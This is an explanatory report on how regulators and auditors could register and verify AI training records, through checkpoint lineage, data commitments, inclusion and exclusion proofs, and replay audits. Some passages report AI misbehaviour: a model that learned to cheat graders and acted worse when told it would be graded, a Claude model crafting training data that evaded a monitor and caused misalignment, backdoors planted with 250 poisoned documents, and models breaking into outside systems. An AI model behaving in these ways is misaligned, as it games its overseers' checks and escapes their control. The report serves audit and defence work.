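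Some checkpointing methods produce a model state that never existed during training. *LayerCheck* (2026) saves only the layers that have changed most since their last save. After a failure, it loads the newest saved copy of each layer and resumes training, so the restored model can mix layers from different steps. An auditor who repeated the training up to the failure would arrive at different weights. The registry entry for such a restart has to give the step number of every layer and mark the mixture as a new starting point.

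After a rollback, a step number no longer uniquely identifies a checkpoint. In one case reported in *K2-Horizon*, the error began to climb at step 84,114, and the run continued to step 84,547 before the team resumed from step 82,001. There may well have been two checkpoints for step 84,250, one on the abandoned branch and one on the path to the finished model. Each registry entry therefore needs its own number and its parent's number. The entries then form a chain in the order they arrived, and the parent numbers form a tree that shows which checkpoint each one descends from. Each entry should also record whether anyone changed the data, code or settings at the restart.

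An auditor could not tell from the surviving branch of a training run that another branch was missing, because even honest repetitions can diverge. When the K2 Team repeatedly resumed training from step 199,500, six attempts reached step 199,538. In five of them the error jumped around that point, at slightly different steps, and in the sixth it did not.

When a developer gives up on a branch or a whole run, it should register the last checkpoint and mark the branch or run as abandoned. The registry cannot confirm that the developer deleted the files, since someone may have made a copy. But an auditor will know that the branch or run existed and can ask what data the developer used to train it.

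### Merged and distilled models

Merging checkpoints is one of the easiest events to check, because an auditor with the parent files could repeat the calculation in minutes. The registry entry for an average of checkpoints, such as the one that began *K2-Horizon*'s mid-training, needs to include the commitments of all the parents, each parent's share of the average and the merging code.

Distillation trains a new model to imitate the outputs of another, called the teacher. No weights pass between the two, so the new model's entry has to name the teacher by its commitment and treat the teacher's outputs as training data. If the teacher belongs to another company, the developer has no teacher weights to commit to and can record only the teacher's name, the dates and the outputs it received. In on-policy distillation, which the K2 Team used for its smallest model, the new model writes the answers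 and the teachers correct them, so the record needs both the answers and the corrections.

The K2 Team also generated about ten trillion tokens of synthetic text for pre-training. If every model that contributed text counted as a teacher, family trees would soon become unmanageable. A registry could require developers to name a teacher only when its output exceeds a set share of the data.

### Reinforcement learning

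A developer cannot commit in advance to the data for reinforcement learning, because the model produces most of it during training. Before training starts, the developer can commit to the tasks, the scoring programs and the software in which the model will act. After each update, it can also commit to the model's attempts, their scores and the random seeds. Some of what the model interacts with will change. For example, the K2 Team trained one specialist model with a search engine, which may return different pages a month later, so the record would have to include the pages the model saw.

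Saving the full state after every short update would take a lot of storage. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts a full checkpoint of a 70-billion-weight model at about 840 GB and an incremental one, which contains only the changes, at 5 to 20 GB. A developer could register the attempts after each update, incremental saves fairly often, and the full state less often. Each incremental entry has to name the save it builds on. If the developer loses one file in the series, nobody can rebuild the checkpoints that follow it, up to the next full save.

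Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues leave reinforcement learning out of their design and list it as an open problem. This is a serious gap because developers now rely on reinforcement learning for many of their models' abilities.

### Several sites and continual updates

If several data centres train one model in lockstep, each may hold only part of the training state. Each site can compute a Merkle root for its part, and the developer can combine the roots into one entry. The entry must record which site held which part and at which step, or the developer could combine parts from different steps. If the sites instead train separate copies and average them from time to time, each copy is a branch and each average is a merger of those branches.

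The registry would still depend on the developer's account of what each site held. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes that individual chips occasionally log a short hash of the weights in their memory, ideally signed by the chip. An auditor could compare these logs with the registered parts. The report estimates that this is one to five years away.

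A model that the developer keeps updating has no final training step to seal. The registry could seal the record on regular dates and at every release, and each seal would start the next period. Each entry would have to give the previous seal, the computation and data added since then, and the running total. Without the total, a developer could build a substantially new model from updates that each stayed below the threshold.

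### Keeping the files

A developer could save space and still be able to open its commitments by keeping one checkpoint every 5,000 steps and recomputing the others on demand. Recomputing each missing checkpoint would take at most 4,750 steps, or about 1% of *K2-Horizon*'s pre-training. The result has to match the original bit for bit, but processors normally add numbers in varying order and round slightly differently each time. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues report that exact repeatability slowed training by 1.6 to 8.2% for a 7-billion-weight model on eight processors, and some ways of dividing a larger model among chips would slow it more. The developer would also have to keep the old software, and perhaps the old hardware, in working order.

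Trainers can also save space by storing only a random selection of training segments. In SciCheck, a random draw after each epoch's commitment selects the segments that the verifier will check, and the trainer deletes the rest. This reduced storage by a factor of 5 to 17 in tests on models with at most 500,000 weights. Nguyen and colleagues found a flaw in drawing a fixed number of segments one epoch at a time. Once that number has been drawn, the trainer knows that nobody will check the remaining segments. They suggest giving every segment the same independent chance of selection.

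A bigger drawback for a registry is that an auditor with a new question in 2030 could examine only the segments that happened to survive. Since one reason to register checkpoints now is that better tests may be developed later, the rules should require developers to keep a regular series of full checkpoints for a fixed number of years.

A developer might welcome the loss of an embarrassing file, so the holder needs to check that the files still exist. Cryptographers developed proofs of retrievability in the 2000s so that people could check whether a cloud company still had their data. The developer could encrypt a checkpoint and add enough redundancy to rebuild it from any 90% of the resulting blocks, which makes the archive about 11% larger. The developer registers a Merkle root for the blocks, and the holder periodically requests 100 random blocks with their membership proofs.

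If more than 10% of the blocks are missing, the chance that all 100 requested blocks are available is below 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000. If fewer are missing, the developer can still rebuild the file. The holder sees only encrypted blocks, so it learns nothing about the weights. But the test only checks whether the blocks are available at the time of the request, and a developer that had lost the decryption key would still pass.

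In 2026, advocates of preserving retired AI models proposed using such proofs, which they called "proof of retention". A developer would regularly publish a short proof that it still had the file it registered when it archived the model. Anthropic, for example, promised in November 2025 to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists, but outsiders have no way to check. The advocates concede that a developer could register a file full of zeros and still produce valid proofs, so an auditor would have to examine the original file. With checkpoints from a training run, the auditor can also test each one against the ones before and after it, if the developer kept those too.

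Keeping many checkpoints increases the risk of theft. Checkpoints from late in a run may be nearly as capable as the finished model, and the full training state would help a thief continue training. A thief who wanted only to use the model could ignore the optimizer values and take 810 GB instead of 5.67 TB. Developers can reduce the risk by keeping the archive offline and encrypted, with the key split among several people so that no one can open the archive alone. They must then ensure that enough of those people can still produce their parts of the key when an auditor asks, perhaps ten years later.

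## Committing to the training data

An auditor testing a checkpoint also needs the data it was trained on. A developer could register that data at several stages of preparation, and the stage determines which questions anyone can answer later.

### What to commit to

Developers start with a raw collection of web pages, books, code and other files. Their software extracts the text and removes duplicates, spam and other unwanted material, which leaves a filtered collection. It then splits the documents into tokens, repeats some sources more than others, and shuffles everything into the ordered stream used to train the model.

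A commitment to the raw collection creates a fixed record of the data the developer gathered before filtering. An auditor could use it to check whether the developer copied a website that forbids copying, or whether it ever held a particular set of stolen medical records. Finding those files wouldn't show that the model learned from them, since the filters may have removed them.

The filtered collection is better for questions about what the model could have learned. An auditor could search it for instructions on making weapons, for example. With both collections, the auditor can rerun the filters on a sample of raw files and check whether they remove what the developer claimed. But the filtered collection doesn't show how many times the model was trained on a document, or whether training ended before reaching it.

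The ordered stream does show this, and an auditor also needs it to repeat a training step or calculate the total amount of training. It is less useful for questions about origin, because the tokens don't include a web address or licence. Each sequence therefore needs a link to its source documents, and each filtered document needs a link to its raw file.

Registering all three versions takes little extra storage. At four bytes each, the 15.1 trillion tokens in the first phase of *K2-Horizon*'s pre-training would fill about 60 TB, which is small compared with petabytes of checkpoints. If the developer commits to the shuffling code and the random seed, it can rebuild the token stream from the filtered collection and may not have to store it.

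*Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026), a paper on paying suppliers of training data, describes a ledger that links a collection of documents to the order in which they were used. The developer first registers a Merkle root for the list of document IDs. After each training step, or at chosen checkpoints, it records which IDs were in the batch and commits to the new weights. The IDs must be digests of the documents, because if they were only catalogue numbers, the developer could replace a document's text without changing the root. The scheme's checks compare entries only with each other and with the starting and final weights, so an invented but consistent list of batches would pass.

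In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025) also commit to each document's source, preprocessing and licence. In a copyright dispute, this prevents the developer from later claiming to have relied on a different licence, but it does not show that the recorded licence was valid. Many widely used datasets have missing or ambiguous licence information, so a developer may record the wrong licence in good faith.

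In ZkAudit, a system described in the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), the developer commits to the dataset and the weights without needing to know what auditors will ask. Auditors can later request any computation over them, but the results apply only to the version of the data that the developer registered.

### Proving that a document was included

Suppose a developer says it trained a model on a certain set of safety demonstrations. To prove that one demonstration was in the registered collection, it hands over that demonstration, its salt and a membership proof. If *K2-Horizon*'s 15.1 trillion tokens came in documents of 1,000 tokens each, the tree would have about 15 billion leaves, and the proof would contain 34 digests, or 1,088 bytes.

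The proof establishes that the document was in the collection when the developer registered it, but the developer may still have skipped that document during training. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar, 2023) suggests a way to test whether a model was trained on particular data. Under its proposal, a public trust would license training data to companies and hide secret pairs of inputs and answers in the data. A model trained on the data should give the secret answers, and other models should not. Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar were unsure whether any method could hide such pairs and detect them reliably without harming the model. A company could also pass the test if it added its own data to the trust's.

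Membership proofs work when the developer wants to show that it used particular data. They don't help a novelist who suspects that a company trained on a pirated book, because the company won't volunteer the proof. The novelist needs the company to prove that the book was absent from the training data.

### Proving that a document was excluded

To prove that a document is absent, the developer has to account for every document in the collection. It can do this efficiently by sorting the digests numerically before building the Merkle tree. If the novel's digest begins with 7a5, the developer shows two neighbouring leaves that begin with 7a3 and 7a9. No leaf lies between them, so the novel is not in the collection. The auditor also has to know that the whole list is in order, since the developer could otherwise have put the novel's digest somewhere else in the list.

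Sorting the digests conflicts with random salts, because the novelist cannot compute where a salted digest of the book would belong. Without salts, however, anyone could confirm guesses about the neighbouring documents. One solution is a verifiable random function. The developer computes every digest with a single secret key and can prove that a particular digest is correct without revealing the key.

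A search for whole documents will miss a chapter copied into a longer web page. The method of Liu and Sharma therefore records a hash for every run of L consecutive tokens, which they call a window:

H(r) = d(r)·aᴸ⁻¹ + d(r+1)·aᴸ⁻² + … + d(r+L−1) mod p

Here d(r) is the number representing the token at position r, a is a fixed base, and p is a large prime. The software can compute each hash quickly from the previous one. Liu and Sharma store the results in a Bloom filter, a compact table that sometimes reports a false match but never misses an item stored in it. If the table reports no match for a passage, none of the recorded windows contains that passage.

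A registry should not publish such hashes in order. From two neighbouring values, anyone who knows a, L and p can calculate

H(r+1) − a·H(r) = d(r+L) − d(r)·aᴸ mod p

which depends on only two tokens. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are about ten billion possible pairs, few enough for a computer to search. Repeating this along the stream would recover the text. The developer can keep the hashes and commit to them, and answer queries in a way that reveals only the result.

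The method finds only exact matches. Changing one token alters every window that contains it, so a copy with one change in every L tokens shares no window with the original. Shorter windows are harder to evade, but they also match common phrases. A paraphrase or translation may contain no matching windows. Software that compares meaning can find some of these, but it has to work on the text itself, and someone must decide how much similarity counts as a copy.

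Even a perfect search covers only the registered data, and the developer may have trained on the novel without registering it. Chan and colleagues treat ruling out other data as a separate problem from showing that a dataset was used. To rule it out, they would ask for checkpoints and the positions of the data used between them, and repeat selected parts of the training.

Akgül and colleagues cite research on membership inference, which tests whether a finished model knows a particular record, such as a book. The research shows that these tests can neither reliably confirm nor reliably refute that the record was in the training data. Testing the finished model would be easier, but they conclude that developers should commit to the data beforehand.

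### Proof of training data

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, gave an early definition of what a developer would have to prove. A developer trains on a dataset D\* and obtains the weights W\*. It gives the auditor a dataset D, which may be false, and a witness, meaning evidence about the computation. A valid procedure must satisfy two conditions:

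- If the developer is honest, the auditor accepts with probability at least 1 − δ₁.
- If D differs from D\*, the auditor rejects with probability at least 1 − δ₂, whatever false evidence the developer could feasibly compute.

Both δ₁ and δ₂ are much smaller than 1/2. The method uses the series of checkpoints saved during training as the witness, since developers already save these. The auditor sees the data and the weights and must keep them secret.

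Choi and colleagues did not claim to meet this definition. They pointed out that any practical check would almost certainly miss a lie about a few documents, and focused on catching larger lies.

Their defence against forged histories starts from the data. A cheat might choose starting weights close to the finished model, or arrange the documents so that training moves the weights in a convenient direction. To prevent this, the developer has to compute its random seed from the dataset:

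s = H(H(d₁), H(d₂), …, H(dₐ), r)

The documents are d₁ to dₐ, and r is a short random number that lets the developer repeat the experiment with another seed. The seed determines the starting weights and the order of the documents. If the developer later changes one letter in a document, the seed changes too. This gives different starting weights and an unrelated order, so the old checkpoints no longer match the training data.

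To test whether the checkpoints fit the declared order, Choi and colleagues used the fact that a model briefly remembers what it has just seen. For a document d and weights W, they define memorization as

M(d, W) = average loss on unseen documents − loss on d

where loss is the prediction error. M should jump at the first checkpoint after the model trains on d and then fade.

They tested this on a version of GPT-2 with 124 million weights, trained for 18,000 steps with a checkpoint saved every 1,000. On average, memorization of each stretch of data peaked at the first checkpoint after the model trained on it. They found the same pattern in published models with 70 million to a billion weights, and it was clearer in the larger ones. The pattern was weaker near the end of training, when the weights change less. The auditor needs to test only about 1% of the documents, and the new checks together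 add about 1.3% to the training computation.

The test exposed several kinds of forgery. When the researchers joined two training runs and presented them as one, the model's memory of earlier data stopped abruptly at the join. When they faked intermediate checkpoints by averaging two real ones, the expected peaks were missing. The test could also detect when a developer had skipped even a small amount of the declared data.

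The test could not detect extra data. Choi and colleagues added 50% more text of the same kind to one stretch of training, and in another trial added 5% computer code. Neither addition changed the result, because the auditor can test only documents on the declared list. Repeating that stretch of training revealed the additions, but choosing which stretches to repeat is difficult. The researchers acknowledged that their methods would miss a modest addition to a few stretches, and so could not yet detect copyright violations or inserted backdoors.

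In September 2026, Liu and Sharma tried a statistical test of this kind and their own method on the same deceptions. The statistical test did not reliably detect added data, because a model can memorize all the declared documents and still have trained on others. Their own method, which also repeats a random sample of training steps, did catch the additions. The memorization test can therefore check with little compute that a checkpoint came from the declared data, but it cannot show that the developer used no other data.

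### Data that appear during training

The seed method requires the developer to have the whole dataset before training starts. For data that arrive in large batches, Choi and colleagues suggest computing a new seed for each batch. They exclude reinforcement learning, which cannot meet this requirement.

Synthetic text is the easiest case because the developer usually generates it before training and can register it like any other document. Developers use some of it to shape the model's character. According to The News International's *Anthropic paper reveals Sci-Fi’s role in AI self-preservation behaviors*, Anthropic found that training on synthetic stories about AI systems acting ethically cut misaligned behaviour by a factor of three or more.

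The final text may not be enough for an auditor, because a developer could have a model paraphrase a forbidden book, train on the result and pass any exact search for the original. The entry should therefore also commit to the prompts and any source documents that the generating model received, so that an auditor could search them for the original book.

In reinforcement learning, the tasks and scoring programs shape the model's behavior as much as the text does. The Astral Codex Ten blog post *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an Anthropic experiment from August 2026 in which researchers trained a version of Claude on the most badly flawed environments they could find. The model learned to cheat on graded tasks. On other requests it behaved no worse than the ordinary version, unless the researchers told it that it would be graded. An auditor with only the transcripts would see the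 cheating, but would need the scoring programs to establish that training had rewarded it.

Training data can include a very large number of records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million transcripts, including some from reinforcement-learning environments. A developer can register that many transcripts, but finding the right ones is harder. Anthropic had first searched about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it thought Claude might have had internet access. It later discovered that it had missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth case of a model breaking into an outside system. A developer that promises a complete list of its training data could also leave some out by mistake.

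Developers may also train on conversations with users. Because new conversations arrive continually, the developer should commit to each batch before training on it and record which version of the model was used in the conversations. Many conversations contain personal information, and users may later ask the developer to delete them.

### Keeping data that the developer has to delete

A registry works best if developers keep their data for many years, but the law may require them to delete some of it sooner. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right, with exceptions, to have their personal data erased. Copyright owners may insist that a developer destroy unlicensed copies. In 2025, Anthropic agreed to destroy pirated book files as part of a settlement with authors. But in May 2025, a US court hearing a copyright case ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations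 that it would otherwise have deleted, including some that users had asked it to delete.

Salting each document separately makes the conflict easier to manage. The developer can delete a document and its salt but keep the leaf, so the proofs for the other documents still work. The leaf reveals nothing by itself, but regulators would have to decide whether this counts as erasure. The developer also has to remove the document from the token stream and from any search index, which may contain unsalted hashes of it.

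For a pirated book, it may be better to delete the file and keep the salt, which is useless to anyone who doesn't already have the book. If the author later supplies a copy, the developer can hash it with the salt and compare the result with the leaf. This works only if the copy is byte-for-byte identical to the deleted file, so a different edition or scan would not match.

Even a few deletions could prevent an auditor from repeating training steps exactly. Each of *K2-Horizon*'s batches contains 33.6 million tokens, or about 33,600 documents if each document has 1,000 tokens. If the developer had to delete one document in every 10,000, spread at random, an average batch would lose between three and four documents, and only about 3% of batches would remain complete. An auditor could repeat a step without the missing documents and allow for a small difference in the result, but a dishonest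 developer could exploit that allowance.

The simplest remedy is to run the checks that need complete batches soon after training, before most deletion requests arrive. For later checks, lawmakers could allow an independent custodian to keep an encrypted copy of the data that only auditors may open. Some people would object, particularly if the copy contained their medical records, and a custodian holding many developers' data would attract thieves.

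A developer could also falsely claim a legal duty to delete files that are incriminating. The registry should therefore require developers to record the leaf, date and legal reason for each deletion. An auditor could check a sample of these entries against the original deletion requests. Deleting a document from the archive does not remove what the model learned from it, so an auditor may still need to know that the model trained on it.

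### Accurate records of harmful data

A developer can register its data honestly and still train a dangerous model, because a very small amount of bad data can be enough. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) studied backdoors, hidden behaviours that appear only when the input contains a particular trigger. It found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models with 600 million to 13 billion weights, while 100 were not. The largest models saw over 20 times as much clean data as the smallest, but this did not protect them. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest models' training tokens.

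In most of these experiments, the backdoor only made the model produce gibberish. The same pattern also held when Souly and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 8 billion weights so that the trigger made it comply with harmful requests. In a separate test, further training on clean data gradually weakened a backdoor. The largest model tested had 13 billion weights, so much larger models may need more documents.

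An auditor is unlikely to find a few hundred poisoned documents among billions by chance. If 250 of 15 billion documents are poisoned, someone who reads 10,000 at random has about a 1 in 6,000 chance of seeing one, and might not recognise it. The developer may not know about them either, because much of the data comes from the public web, where an outsider could have planted them.

Automatic screening can cover the whole collection, but harmful data can pass it. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, October 2026) reported that a Claude model had written training data that passed a monitor similar to those Anthropic uses in production and still made a small research model misaligned. Anthropic also uses other defences, and the test favoured the attacker because Claude could practise against the monitor and make many attempts. But a developer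 that wanted to deceive an auditor would have similar advantages if it knew which filter the auditor planned to use.

Training data can have harmful effects even when nothing in it is harmful. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), which presents a benchmark for such effects, cites several experiments in which training on harmless or unrelated data made models broadly misaligned. Astral Codex Ten describes a milder case, in which researchers trained a model to give birds their 19th-century names and it began to express 19th-century opinions about women. An auditor who read every document in that dataset would have found only bird names. Even if a developer proves that every registered document passed a filter, the model may still be unsafe, so auditors have to test the model as well.

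The record becomes more useful once someone finds a problem. If a tester finds a backdoor in a released model, the auditor can have the developer search the committed stream for the trigger to find which documents contain it and when the model trained on them. Other developers can search their own registered data for the same documents.

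## Checking a training record by re-running samples of it

An auditor can test a registered checkpoint by replay, which means repeating the training that supposedly led to it from an earlier checkpoint and comparing the results. Repeating a whole run would take as much computation as the original, so the auditor repeats a small random sample of steps. The strength of this evidence depends mostly on how many steps a cheat would have to falsify. Replay also assumes that honestly performed training steps give the same result when repeated, but by default they often don't.

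### From the seal to the comparison

*REPLAYAUDIT* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes replay for a client who pays an outside provider to fine-tune a model. Before training, the two sign a specification that names the base model, the settings and the Merkle root of the dataset. At each step, the provider commits to a record of the batch, the training state and the reported error, and chains it to the previous record. Every few steps it also saves the full training state. When training ends, the provider seals the full record by sending the auditor the last value of the chain, a Merkle root over all the steps and a digest of the final weights.

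The auditor checks the chain and acknowledges the seal before selecting steps to re-run. It then waits for the next number from a public randomness beacon, which several organisations run jointly so that none of them can predict its output. It hashes that number with the end of the chain and uses the result to pick the steps. For each one, the provider opens the nearest earlier checkpoint and the batches that follow it. The auditor loads the checkpoint, re-runs the training up to the chosen step, and compares each result with the sealed record. It rejects the run if anything differs or if the provider cannot open a commitment.

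Choosing the random sample of steps after the provider has committed to the training record prevents the provider from computing only those steps honestly. Because the commitment has already fixed every step, the sample also has a known chance of including a bad one.

The provider must also have only one try. Suppose ten of 200 steps are false and the auditor re-runs ten. The provider passes about 59% of the time. If it could change a trivial detail and seal the record again after an unlucky draw, it would pass in fewer than two tries on average. Xia and colleagues therefore require that the provider cannot choose among several seals or several beacon numbers. Liu and Sharma, whose method makes a draw after every step, allow one attempt per run and count an abandoned attempt as a failure. This would penalize many large runs, because developers often roll them back for innocent reasons. A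 registry could instead keep the abandoned branch on the record and audit it too.

### What a sample can show

If a run has N steps, of which k are bad, and the auditor re-runs s steps chosen at random, the chance of finding at least one bad step is

P = 1 − C(N−k, s) / C(N, s)

C(N, s) is the number of ways to choose s steps from N, and C(N−k, s) is the number of those choices that miss all k bad steps. For N = 200 and s = 10, Xia and colleagues calculate that the chance of sampling at least one bad step is 5.0% if one step is bad, 22.8% if five are, and 40.9% if ten are.

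A step is bad only if its result does not follow from its inputs. If the provider skips the update at step 50, every later checkpoint will differ from what it should have been, but steps 51 onwards may still be computed correctly from the wrong starting point. An auditor who re-runs only step 60 will then find nothing wrong. The skipped update therefore counts as one bad step, however much it changes the finished model.

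If an auditor checks each step independently with probability p, the chance of finding at least one of k bad steps is 1 − (1−p)ᵏ. An auditor who checks 1% of the steps has only a 9.6% chance of finding at least one of ten bad ones.

Sampling is much better at putting an upper limit on the share of bad steps. If 0.1% of steps were bad, 3,000 random checks would find at least one 95% of the time. So if all 3,000 pass, the auditor can rule out a share above 0.1% with 95% confidence, whether the run had 100,000 steps or 100 million. The table compares Cankaya's figures for this kind of guarantee with the chance of catching ten bad steps in a run of 450,000, the length of the first pre-training phase of the largest K2-Horizon model.

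| Clean checks | Share of bad steps ruled out (95% confidence) | Chance of catching at least one of ten bad steps in 450,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | above 2.95% | 0.2% |
| 300 | above 0.99% | 0.7% |
| 1,000 | above 0.30% | 2.2% |
| 3,000 | above 0.10% | 6.5% |
| 10,000 | above 0.03% | 20% |

Replay can therefore show that nearly all of a model's training happened as declared, but it is poor at ruling out a small addition. A small addition can be enough to plant a backdoor. Earlier experiments planted one with 250 poisoned documents, which would fit easily into one K2-Horizon batch. To have a 95% chance of catching at least one of ten bad steps, an auditor would have to re-run about 26% of the training.

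A low chance of detection may still deter a developer that wants to stay hidden. Cankaya borrows the rule from cryptography that cheating is not worthwhile when the chance of detection times the loss from getting caught exceeds the expected gain. At a 9.6% chance, that loss would have to be more than ten times the expected gain. Repeated audits raise the chance of detection if the developer keeps its files. Ten audits over the years, each of a different 1% of the steps, would have a 65% chance of finding at least one of the ten bad steps.

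These calculations count only the steps checked, but to check one, an auditor has to re-run training from the last saved checkpoint. If a developer saved the full training state every 250 steps, reaching a random step would take about 125 steps on average. The 300 checks in the table would then require some 38,000 steps, or about 8% of the run. If the developer kept only one checkpoint in every 5,000 steps, as the K2 Team usually did, 300 checks would mean repeating nearly all of the training. The storage rules therefore largely determine how much computing an audit takes. The auditor would also check the steps leading up to each sampled one, provided the developer had registered a digest of each result, but neighbouring steps provide less evidence about the whole run than independently drawn ones.

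### Proof-of-Learning

The method goes back to *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021), which proposed two uses for it. In a dispute over a stolen model, the real owner could show a court the model's training history. A company that outsources training across machines it doesn't control could also check that each machine did its share of the work.

In one scheme, the trainer logs checkpoints during the run, along with a list of the data in each batch. An honest and trusted verifier later receives the log, re-runs steps of its choice and checks that the results are close to the logged ones. To save effort, the verifier concentrates on the steps where the weights changed most. The scheme requires extra logging but no change to the model or the training algorithm.

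Jia and colleagues argued that forging such a log, by working backwards from the finished weights to a plausible training history, would take at least as much computation as training the model. Later research found that the method's guarantees are weaker than they had claimed.

Even if the original claim had held, it would not fully meet a registry's needs. Jia and colleagues defined a forgery as a log that takes less computation to make than honest training. That definition suits a thief or a lazy contractor, who cheats to save money. A developer hiding forbidden data from a government might be willing to use more computation on a false record than it used to train the model. Regular deadlines for commitments during the run make such a record harder to fake.

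### Using statistics to choose the steps

Checking the steps with the largest updates assumes that cheating detectably changes the training statistics. Versions of this idea were tested in two systems published in November 2026, and whether the assumption held depended on the kind of cheating.

SciCheck, a system by Nguyen and colleagues for checking scientific models, combines statistics with replay. The verifying scientist trains a reference model under the same blueprint and uses its statistics, such as the size and consistency of the gradients, to build a program that tests whether another run looks normal. The scientist also re-runs ten random segments of 50 steps from the submitted run. The researchers tested SciCheck on three types of small network with 100,000 to 500,000 weights. In these tests, they tampered with gradients, mislabelled the data, or trained for only part of the run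 and made up the rest.

The full system scored between 0.906 and 0.976 on F1, a measure that penalises both missed cheats and false alarms and equals 1 for a perfect detector. It rejected between 0% and 4.4% of honest runs, depending on the type of network. Nearly all of its success came from replay. The statistical judge could not tell invented stretches from real ones, because the cheat had filled them with slightly altered statistics from its own genuine training.

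Replay caught the fake segments roughly as often as the formula predicts. When a tenth of the run was fake, checking ten segments missed it 31 to 49% of the time, depending on the type of network, against a predicted maximum of 35%. When half the run was fake, checking ten segments always caught it. The researchers calculate that checking 29 segments would catch a run that is one-tenth fake at least 95% of the time.

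Checking one submission by replay took less than 1.5 seconds, but the whole procedure used 1.5 to 2.3 times the computing resources needed to retrain the model, mainly because of the reference run. That overhead rules out the statistical half of SciCheck for very large models. The scheme requires a verifying scientist who has the data and follows the rules, and the draws must stay hidden until the trainer has committed to the whole run. The experiments did not include a working ledger.

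ReplayAudit, a system by Xia and colleagues, uses statistics only to choose which steps to replay, never to accept or reject a run. It ranks the sealed steps by how sharply the reported error changed and how far the weights moved. It takes about 80% of its sample from the most unusual 15% and draws the rest from all the remaining steps. It then replays each chosen step to determine whether it is genuine.

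The researchers first tested the ranking on a 7-billion-weight model over 200 steps. In some runs they quadrupled the learning rate at five steps, and in others they skipped five updates. Over three runs of each kind, the 15% of steps ranked most unusual included nine of the 15 steps with the wrong learning rate but only one of the 15 skipped updates.

This difference determined how long an audit took. For a 100-step run of a model with 1.5 billion weights, the researchers calculated how many steps each method would have to select for a 90% chance of picking a bad one. With five wrong learning rates, the number fell from 37 with purely random sampling to 12 with the other method, and the median audit took 49% less time. With ten, it fell from 20 to 6, and the audit took 67% less time. With five skipped updates, none of which looked unusual, it rose from 37 to 46, and the audit took 38% longer.

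The savings would probably be smaller in practice. Xia and colleagues set the sample sizes using their knowledge of where the bad steps were, which a real auditor would not have. They timed the audits on an honest run so that none would end early with a rejection. The statistics also come from the provider, which could smooth them before sealing the record. An auditor that happens to re-run a step with a false figure can reject the record, but the false figure may lead it to re-run other steps instead. An auditor that expects a careful opponent should therefore draw most of its sample at random.

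In a complete trial, the researchers planted three faults in a 100-step training run of a 7-billion-parameter model. The auditor sampled ten steps, accepted the first seven and rejected the eighth, where the provider had reported no change in the weights. By then the auditor had re-run 34 steps in about 145 seconds, while the whole training run took 363 seconds. Auditing such a short run takes a large share of the training time, but the number of checks needed to limit the share of bad steps does not grow with the length of the run.

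ReplayAudit assumes that the provider and the auditor do not collude and that the provider cannot predict the random draw. The auditor sees the weights and the training data, and needs the same type of processor and the same software as the provider. In the trial, the auditor generated the random numbers after the record was sealed, instead of taking them from a public beacon. A pass does not show that the steps nobody re-ran are correct, or that the data the provider openly committed to is harmless.

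### Checking steps while training continues

Liu and Sharma's *Training Witnesses* avoids the need for a large archive or an outside auditor who sees everything. The developer's own machines re-run about 1% of the steps during training, when the data and weights are already in memory, and a sealed program signs the results. A verifier later reads the signed record.

To make this fast enough, the method needs a quick way to record what the weights are after every step. It multiplies each weight matrix W by a fixed matrix Q and hashes the result:

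R = WQ

Q has as many rows as W has columns but far fewer columns than W, so R is much smaller than W. The columns of Q are orthonormal, meaning each has length one and is at right angles to the others. R serves as a fingerprint of the weights, so anyone with a published checkpoint can compute its fingerprint and look for it in the record.

Many different matrices W share the same fingerprint R. But if Q has l columns, a change to one row of W must alter at least l + 1 weights to leave R the same, and a change to that many weights is easier to find by re-running the step.

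At each step, the software commits to the fingerprint of the weights, a hash of the optimizer state and the batch. It runs the step and commits to the results. It then hashes all of these together with material kept secret from the developer, and the resulting hash determines whether to repeat the step. If so, the software reruns the declared training program on the same inputs and compares the fingerprint, the entire optimizer state and one randomly chosen weight with the recorded values. The sealed program limits the size of the training program, because a developer could otherwise hide undeclared data inside it.

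Liu and Sharma tested the method on models with 100 million to 2 billion weights. With the method, training the largest model on two processors took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory. They checked 1% of the steps and detected added, removed and substituted training data with near certainty, at the amounts that earlier research had found sufficient to poison a model.

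The high detection rates apply when the altered data is spread evenly over the run, as it was in these tests. If this makes 500 steps bad, checking 1% of the steps finds at least one of them 99.3% of the time. If a developer put all its forbidden data into ten steps, the same check would find one of them only 9.6% of the time.

The mathematical guarantee for the weights is also weaker than the measured results. If a developer found a change that left the fingerprint intact, the only remaining check on the weights would compare a single weight, and l + 1 is a tiny fraction of two billion. Liu and Sharma searched for such changes in a 100-million-weight model, and the fingerprint still detected every change that meaningfully affected the model's answers.

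The scheme depends entirely on the sealed program, which runs on the developer's computers, hidden inside a deliberately scrambled virtual machine. Liu and Sharma assume that the developer cannot forge the program's behaviour, copy its code or alter it undetected, though they describe some of its protections as best-effort. The verifier must also hold the initial weights and optimizer state, and trust that nobody has hidden anything in them. These assumptions may be reasonable for the public leaderboard of research models they have built, but they are a weak basis for a treaty, because a state could spend years reverse-engineering the program.

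### Why honest re-runs give different answers

Computers store most numbers in training with a limited number of digits and round after each operation, so the order of addition affects the sum. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it gets 1,004 and rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 leaves it at 1,000. If it adds the two 4s first and then adds the 8 to 1,000, it gets 1,008 and rounds to 1,010. A graphics processor splits long sums among thousands of parallel units, and in some operations it adds their results in whatever order they finish.

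The differences are small but start immediately. *DASH* (2026) reports repeating the same gradient calculation ten times. With ordinary software for the attention layers, the largest difference from the reference averaged 0.00024. With software that fixed the order of addition, the difference was zero. Each step of training builds on the last, so a small difference can grow.

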